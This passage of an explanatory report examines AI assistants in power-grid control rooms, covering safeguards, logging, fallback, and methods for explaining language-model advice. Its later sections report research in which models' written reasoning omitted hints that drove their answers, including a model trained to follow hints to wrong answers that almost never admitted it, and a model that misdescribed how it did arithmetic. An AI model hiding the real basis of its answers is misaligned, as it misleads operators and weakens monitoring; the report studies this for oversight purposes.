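| 1 in 100 | 299 | 150 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,500 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 15,000 years |

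CISA recommends testing a system in simple set-ups, then in realistic ones with real hardware, before trying it in production. Engineers can simulate thousands of emergencies in a day, but the results depend on how closely the simulator matches the plant and whether the tests include the emergency that eventually happens.

The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same. A grid that adds solar farms and batteries each year doesn't meet that assumption.

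Even for common events, a good test result can mislead. CISA advises operators to compare a system's false alarms with how often real faults occur. Suppose a detector catches 99% of faults and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal hours. If one hour in a thousand contains a fault, the detector will raise 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones in 100,000 hours. About ten out of eleven alarms will be false, which will surprise an operator who has read only that the detector is "99% accurate".

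### Logs, safe limits and fallback

The rules draw on both sides of the dispute, and some of them would make sense whichever side was right.

| Measure | Where it appears | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Tests against thresholds set in advance | AI Act | Testing |
| Staged tests before production | CISA | Testing |
| Information to help explain outputs, where applicable | AI Act | Reasons |
| Readable models or explanation tools, where possible | CISA | Reasons |
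| Logs of the system's operation | AI Act, CISA | Useful for both |
| Safe limits on what the system can do | CISA | Neither |
| Fallback to control without AI | CISA | Testing, to decide when to switch |

Logs let engineers calculate error rates and reconstruct a particular decision. The AI Act requires companies to keep logs for at least six months, which may be too short. ERCOT found that some price anomalies could go unnoticed for longer, and by then a company that kept logs only for the minimum period would have deleted the evidence. CISA recommends recording inputs, outputs and times. A utility that retrains its model should also keep every version of it.

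Engineers set safe limits on the assumption that the model will sometimes be wrong for reasons nobody has found. For example, they might let a model choose any chlorine dose between 1 and 4 milligrams per litre and have a conventional controller enforce that range. If the model recommends 9, the plant delivers 4 and alerts an operator. The engineers need to know which doses are safe but do not need to understand the model. The drawback is that the controller does not catch wrong doses inside the range, such as 1.5 on a day when the water needs 3.

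CISA also advises operators to set performance thresholds below which a plant returns to non-AI control. This works well when predictions can be checked quickly. For example, a grid operator can compare an hourly demand forecast with actual demand as soon as the hour ends. But a model that predicts transformer failures may be wrong for months before enough outcomes are known to show it. In such cases, a warning that the inputs no longer resemble the training data could trigger the switch sooner.

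Fallback also requires an older system that still works and people who can run it. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, expect AI gradually to replace human labour in American infrastructure, leaving fewer opportunities to intervene in real time. They want operators to build in safeguards now, before reversing course becomes too expensive. One inexpensive precaution would be to run each plant without its AI on a few scheduled days a year, so staff keep their skills and find out whether the old controls still work.

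## Language models as assistants to grid operators

Engineers can set a safe range for a chlorine dose more easily than for advice given in sentences. Several organisations are building assistants that give such advice in grid control rooms. These assistants use language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, which read text and write a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

### The eGridGPT design

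An early example is eGridGPT, a design from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (now the National Laboratory of the Rockies). In *eGridGPT*, Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024) call it the first research effort to apply language models to decisions in a grid control room. Operators may need to find the right rule in several thousand pages of standards and procedures, often with little time. They can also receive more alarms than they can read. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) estimates that Texas operators could have received more than 100,000 alarms a day during the 2021 winter storm, compared with about 1,000 on an average day.

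In the eGridGPT design, advice passes through several checks:

1. An operator asks a question while live measurements from the grid stream in.
2. The language model drafts some possible actions.
3. A digital twin, which is a simulation of the grid based on current data, calculates what each action would do. The system drops those that don't work.
4. The operator can add complications, such as a communications failure, and run the simulation again.
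5. The system removes any action that could cause a major disruption and shows the operator the rest.

The operator then decides what to do. This design relies mainly on testing, because the digital twin can reject a bad suggestion without anyone knowing why the model made it. But it can only catch problems that the simulation includes.

The 2024 design report contains one experimental result, on a clerical task. Operators' and planners' models often use different names for the same equipment, and staff can take weeks to match them. A language model produced a list of matches within a minute. A simulation based on the matched names then gave nearly the same power flow and frequency as one based on the operators' own model. This could save a lot of work, but it provides little evidence of how well a language model would advise operators in an emergency.

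The laboratory has since built more of the system. *AVEVA PI System + AI* (Choi, 2025) presented a proof of concept that connected eGridGPT to control-room software. *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki, 2025) described an alarm tool called SEA-IT, which proposes steps such as recalculating power flows and asks the operator to answer yes or no. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, June 2026) showed SEA-IT's dashboard running on a local AI model, but also listed obstacles, including a lack of training data and extreme events unlike any the AI was trained on. Neither presentation of SEA-IT reports how often its advice is right.

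### Assistants in use in 2026

*Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, two staff members at California's grid operator, CAISO, describes a pilot outage assistant that cites particular maintenance requests and operating procedures in its answers. The assistant consists of several agents, which are language models that can take steps such as searching records or running software. According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, operators tested each agent separately because AI systems can hallucinate, or produce plausible but false statements.

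Khuhro (2026), an executive at the system's supplier, OATI, writes in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that the system is now in production. CAISO oversees reliability for much of the western United States and receives more than 700 new outage requests a day. Reviewing them takes analysts about 40 hours of work per outage day. Each night, the assistant analyses more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes.

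These figures measure speed, and Khuhro gives no figures for mistakes. When an industry panel was asked how to test whether a model misses critical events, its suggestions included comparing the model with classical methods and keeping people involved as a second line of defence. The comparison is the better safeguard, because people in experiments often accepted wrong advice.

EPRI has built aLLarMa, an assistant that answers questions about alarms and keeps the grid's operational data separate from the language model. Operators can compare the model's explanation with a table of results on the same screen, which is useful. EPRI (2026) also says the assistant's guardrails "eliminate hallucinations", but this claim seems too strong. If the model misinterprets a question about today's voltage alarms, for example, it could return an accurate table of yesterday's.

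ERCOT is more cautious. It considers language models promising as supporting tools, but less reliable for critical applications because they are probabilistic and can read only a limited amount of text at once. CISA and its partner agencies advise against letting language models make safety decisions in operational technology.

*Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) cites an expert who said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. Good logs would record what the system read and did, but finding out why it did so is harder. Attribution is one way to try.

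### What changes when the input is text

Suppose line A is overloaded and an assistant has three passages in its context, the text it receives along with the operator's question:

- an alarm saying that line A is overloaded
- a notice from Monday saying that line B has been repaired and is ready for service
- a log entry from Wednesday saying that a crew has gone back to work on line B.

The assistant recommends switching line B into service. Monday's notice is out of date, so this could energize a line while people are working on it. Locks and safety tags should prevent that, but the advice is still dangerously wrong.

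An investigator who wants to attribute this advice must first decide which output to explain. A demand forecast is one number, whereas this output is a text. *ContextCite* (2024), which introduced a widely applicable method for attributing text, starts from the probability that the model would generate the whole response:

p(R | C, Q) = p(r₁ | C, Q) × p(r₂ | C, Q, r₁) × …

Here C is the context, Q is the question, and r₁, r₂ and so on are the tokens of the response R. Each token's probability depends on everything before it.

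An operator cares about the recommended action rather than its wording. "Switch in line B" and "Put line B into service" are the same advice but have different probabilities. If removing a passage from the input only made the other wording more likely, the passage could get a high attribution score without having affected the advice. The investigator can avoid this by measuring how often the model recommends switching in line B, in any wording.

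The investigator must also decide what counts as one input, such as a word, a sentence, a whole document or the result of a calculation. Larger units need fewer runs but give less detail. Some inputs may come from the assistant itself. EPRI's Raphson, which runs grid studies, stores lessons from earlier sessions, so a mistake in one session could influence its work in later ones.

Removing a passage can also create an unnatural prompt. Suppose the notice reads, "Crews have finished repairs on line B. It is ready for service." Without the first sentence, "it" might seem to refer to line A. The model's response to the altered notice may then reveal little about how the model used the original. Interventional Shapley values have a similar problem when they combine a winter evening's demand with a summer night's generation. A better test would replace the notice with a realistic one that gives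 line B a different status, but someone would have to write the replacement.

### Attribution by removing passages

The aim of *ContextCite* is to identify which passages, if any, made a model write a given statement, a task known as context attribution. The method works in three steps:

1. Generate a response as usual and keep it.
2. Remove a random selection of passages and calculate how probable the original response is without them. Repeat this with other selections.
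3. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds of the response from which passages were present. Each passage's coefficient is its score.

This is very similar to LIME, with passages as the inputs. The following invented results show what the investigator might find in the line B example. They give the probability that the model recommends line B in any words, which avoids the problem of wording.

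| Passages in the context | Probability of recommending line B | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 88% | 2 |
| All except Monday's notice | 5% | −3 |
| All except the alarm | 12% | −2 |
| All except Wednesday's log entry | 95% | 3 |

If the other combinations follow the same pattern, the fitted model is

log-odds = −6 + 5 × (notice) + 4 × (alarm) − 1 × (log entry)

where each passage counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is not. The notice has the highest score, so an operator who looks it up will see Monday's date and may realise that it is old. The log entry's score of −1 would interest a developer more. The assistant had the correct information but gave it too little weight.

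ContextCite could miss this because its sparse linear model sets small coefficients to zero. The scores also cannot show which passage is true, because they would be the same if Monday's notice were right and Wednesday's entry were a mistake.

Removing passages one at a time can also miss the influence of repeated information. Suppose a shift summary repeats the notice, and either copy alone is enough to produce the assistant's answer. Removing one copy then changes nothing, so both would score zero. ContextCite sometimes removes both copies together. If it tried every combination equally often, an ordinary linear fit would give each copy a score of 2.5.

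Faster successors to ContextCite do most of the extra runs on a smaller model from the same family. This saves computing time, but the scores are reliable only if the smaller model depends on the same passages as the larger one.

Methods that remove passages from the context cannot attribute advice to something the model learned in training. *CiteEval* (2025), which evaluates citations in generated text, distinguishes sentences based on retrieved documents from those based on earlier parts of the response or on the model's own knowledge. The distinction matters for grid assistants because the eGridGPT design includes training on a utility's procedures and operational records. If Monday's notice were in the training data, the assistant might still recommend line B after the investigator had removed every copy from the context.

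### When the assistant uses tools

Suppose the assistant reads the notice, simulates the grid with line B in service, finds that the overload disappears, and then makes its recommendation. If the investigator removes the notice but keeps the simulation result, the recommendation may hardly change, so most of the credit will go to the simulation. If the investigator instead reruns the assistant from the start without the notice, it may never run that simulation.

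The complete rerun is the better way to find where the mistake began. It needs a copy of the grid data from that moment, because a simulation run the next day would start from different conditions.

eGridGPT's digital twin might also approve the bad advice. A power-flow simulation calculates whether line B could carry the electricity, but not whether a crew is working on it. At the panel that Khuhro describes, a speaker from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory warned that out-of-date data can lead to invalid answers and potentially to cascading failures. An assistant that checks its advice by simulation therefore still needs reliable information about the state of each line.

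### The model's own account of its reasons

An operator could ask the assistant why it recommended line B. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer. In their second report on eGridGPT, Choi and colleagues argue that its recommendations can be explainable because people can follow the messages between its agents. These messages can show which tools the agents used and what results they received. But a language model also generates any reasons given in the messages, and those may not be the reasons that determined the advice.

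In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested how often a model's written reasoning leaves out something that affected its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was A. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

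In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on tasks that rewarded it for following hints to wrong answers. It learned to follow the hints more than 99% of the time, but on most of the tasks its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

The grid assistant could similarly rely on Monday's notice but write that it chose line B for its spare capacity. An operator who checked would find that line B did have spare capacity and might trust the advice more.

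Later results are more encouraging for difficult problems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used more complicated hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When models could use a hint only by working through it in writing, their reasoning almost always showed that they had used it. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) found that longer reasoning generally made a model's behaviour easier to monitor.

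Whether written reasoning reveals what influenced a model's answer seems to depend on whether the model needs that reasoning to reach the answer. A model can copy a professor's answer, or rely on a notice that says line B is ready, without working anything out. A long calculation is more likely to appear in the text, but a stronger model may be able to do more of it without writing anything down. Written reasoning is therefore useful for finding possible influences to test, but its failure to mention an influence is weak evidence that the influence played no part.

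### Tracing the computation inside the model

Removing passages shows how the output depends on the text, but not how the model gets from the text to the output. Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (both 2025) to study this internal process.

The researchers first train a replacement for parts of the model. It imitates their calculations using features, which are internal signals that people can often associate with a concept, such as "a number ending in 6". They then trace how strongly each feature influences other features and the output for a particular prompt, and draw the most important connections as a graph. To check the graph, they suppress or strengthen some features in the original model and see whether its output changes as expected.

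One of their examples is how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The graph showed two calculations running in parallel. One estimated the total, while the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the total ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens.

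The model's answer was right and its explanation described a valid method, so nobody could have discovered by checking the arithmetic that it had used a different one. The model had probably learned to explain addition from text written by people, and learned to add separately. A grid assistant could likewise give a textbook explanation of why power would move to line B, even though it had reached its recommendation some other way.

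Anthropic's researchers said attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that understanding a graph took a few hours even when the prompt was just tens of words long. The replacement model leaves part of the original model's calculation unexplained and may not use the same mechanism. The graphs also don't explain why the model's attention is stronger on some earlier words than others. This is a particular weakness in the line B example, where the investigator wants to know why the assistant's attention was stronger on Monday's notice than on Wednesday's log entry.

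### Testing for causal reasoning about the grid

None of these explanations can show what would happen on the real grid if someone switched line B into service. That requires a reliable simulation or evidence from the grid itself. The accuracy of the model's answer doesn't show whether it reasoned about cause and effect, because a model can reach a wrong answer by reasoning causally from a false notice, or a right one by copying an old case.

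A good way to investigate is to change some facts in the prompt that should alter the advice and some that should not. This test assumes that line B really is available.

| Change to the prompt | Sound advice | Advice from a model that matches familiar phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Line B's capacity is too small for the extra power | Find another solution | May still recommend line B |
| The overload is somewhere line B cannot relieve | Find another solution | May still recommend line B |
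| The notice has different wording but the same meaning | Still recommend line B | May change |

Engineers could generate hundreds of such cases, including grids the model has never seen, and compare its advice with a simulator's results. Consistently good advice would support the claim that the model's output follows cause and effect on the grid. A ContextCite score could not support this claim by itself, because the notice would also score high if the model merely matched the words "ready for service".

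These tests would still not show how the model produces its advice internally. The strongest additional evidence would be an attribution graph with a feature for the predicted flow on each line, if changing that feature also changed the advice correctly. Current methods are far from providing this evidence for a control-room prompt of thousands of words. The model's written reasoning could suggest where to look but could not establish how the model produced its advice.

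When an assistant calls a simulator, much of the causal reasoning happens in the simulator. The model only has to choose sensible actions to simulate and report the results correctly, and engineers can check both from the logs. This may suit grid operators better than a model that calculates power flows itself. Another approach combines language models with explicit knowledge of physics. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon plan to test this in a research control centre, according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*.

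The simulator may also become a learned model, however. POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* reports that researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory have used voltage, power and frequency data to train models that can run some grid studies up to a thousand times faster than physics-based methods. Such a model could check many more suggestions in the time an operator has. But if it learned mostly from normal operation, it could approve bad advice in unusual conditions, where the language model is also likely to give it. Engineers would need to compare it with a physics-based simulator in those conditions before using it as a check.
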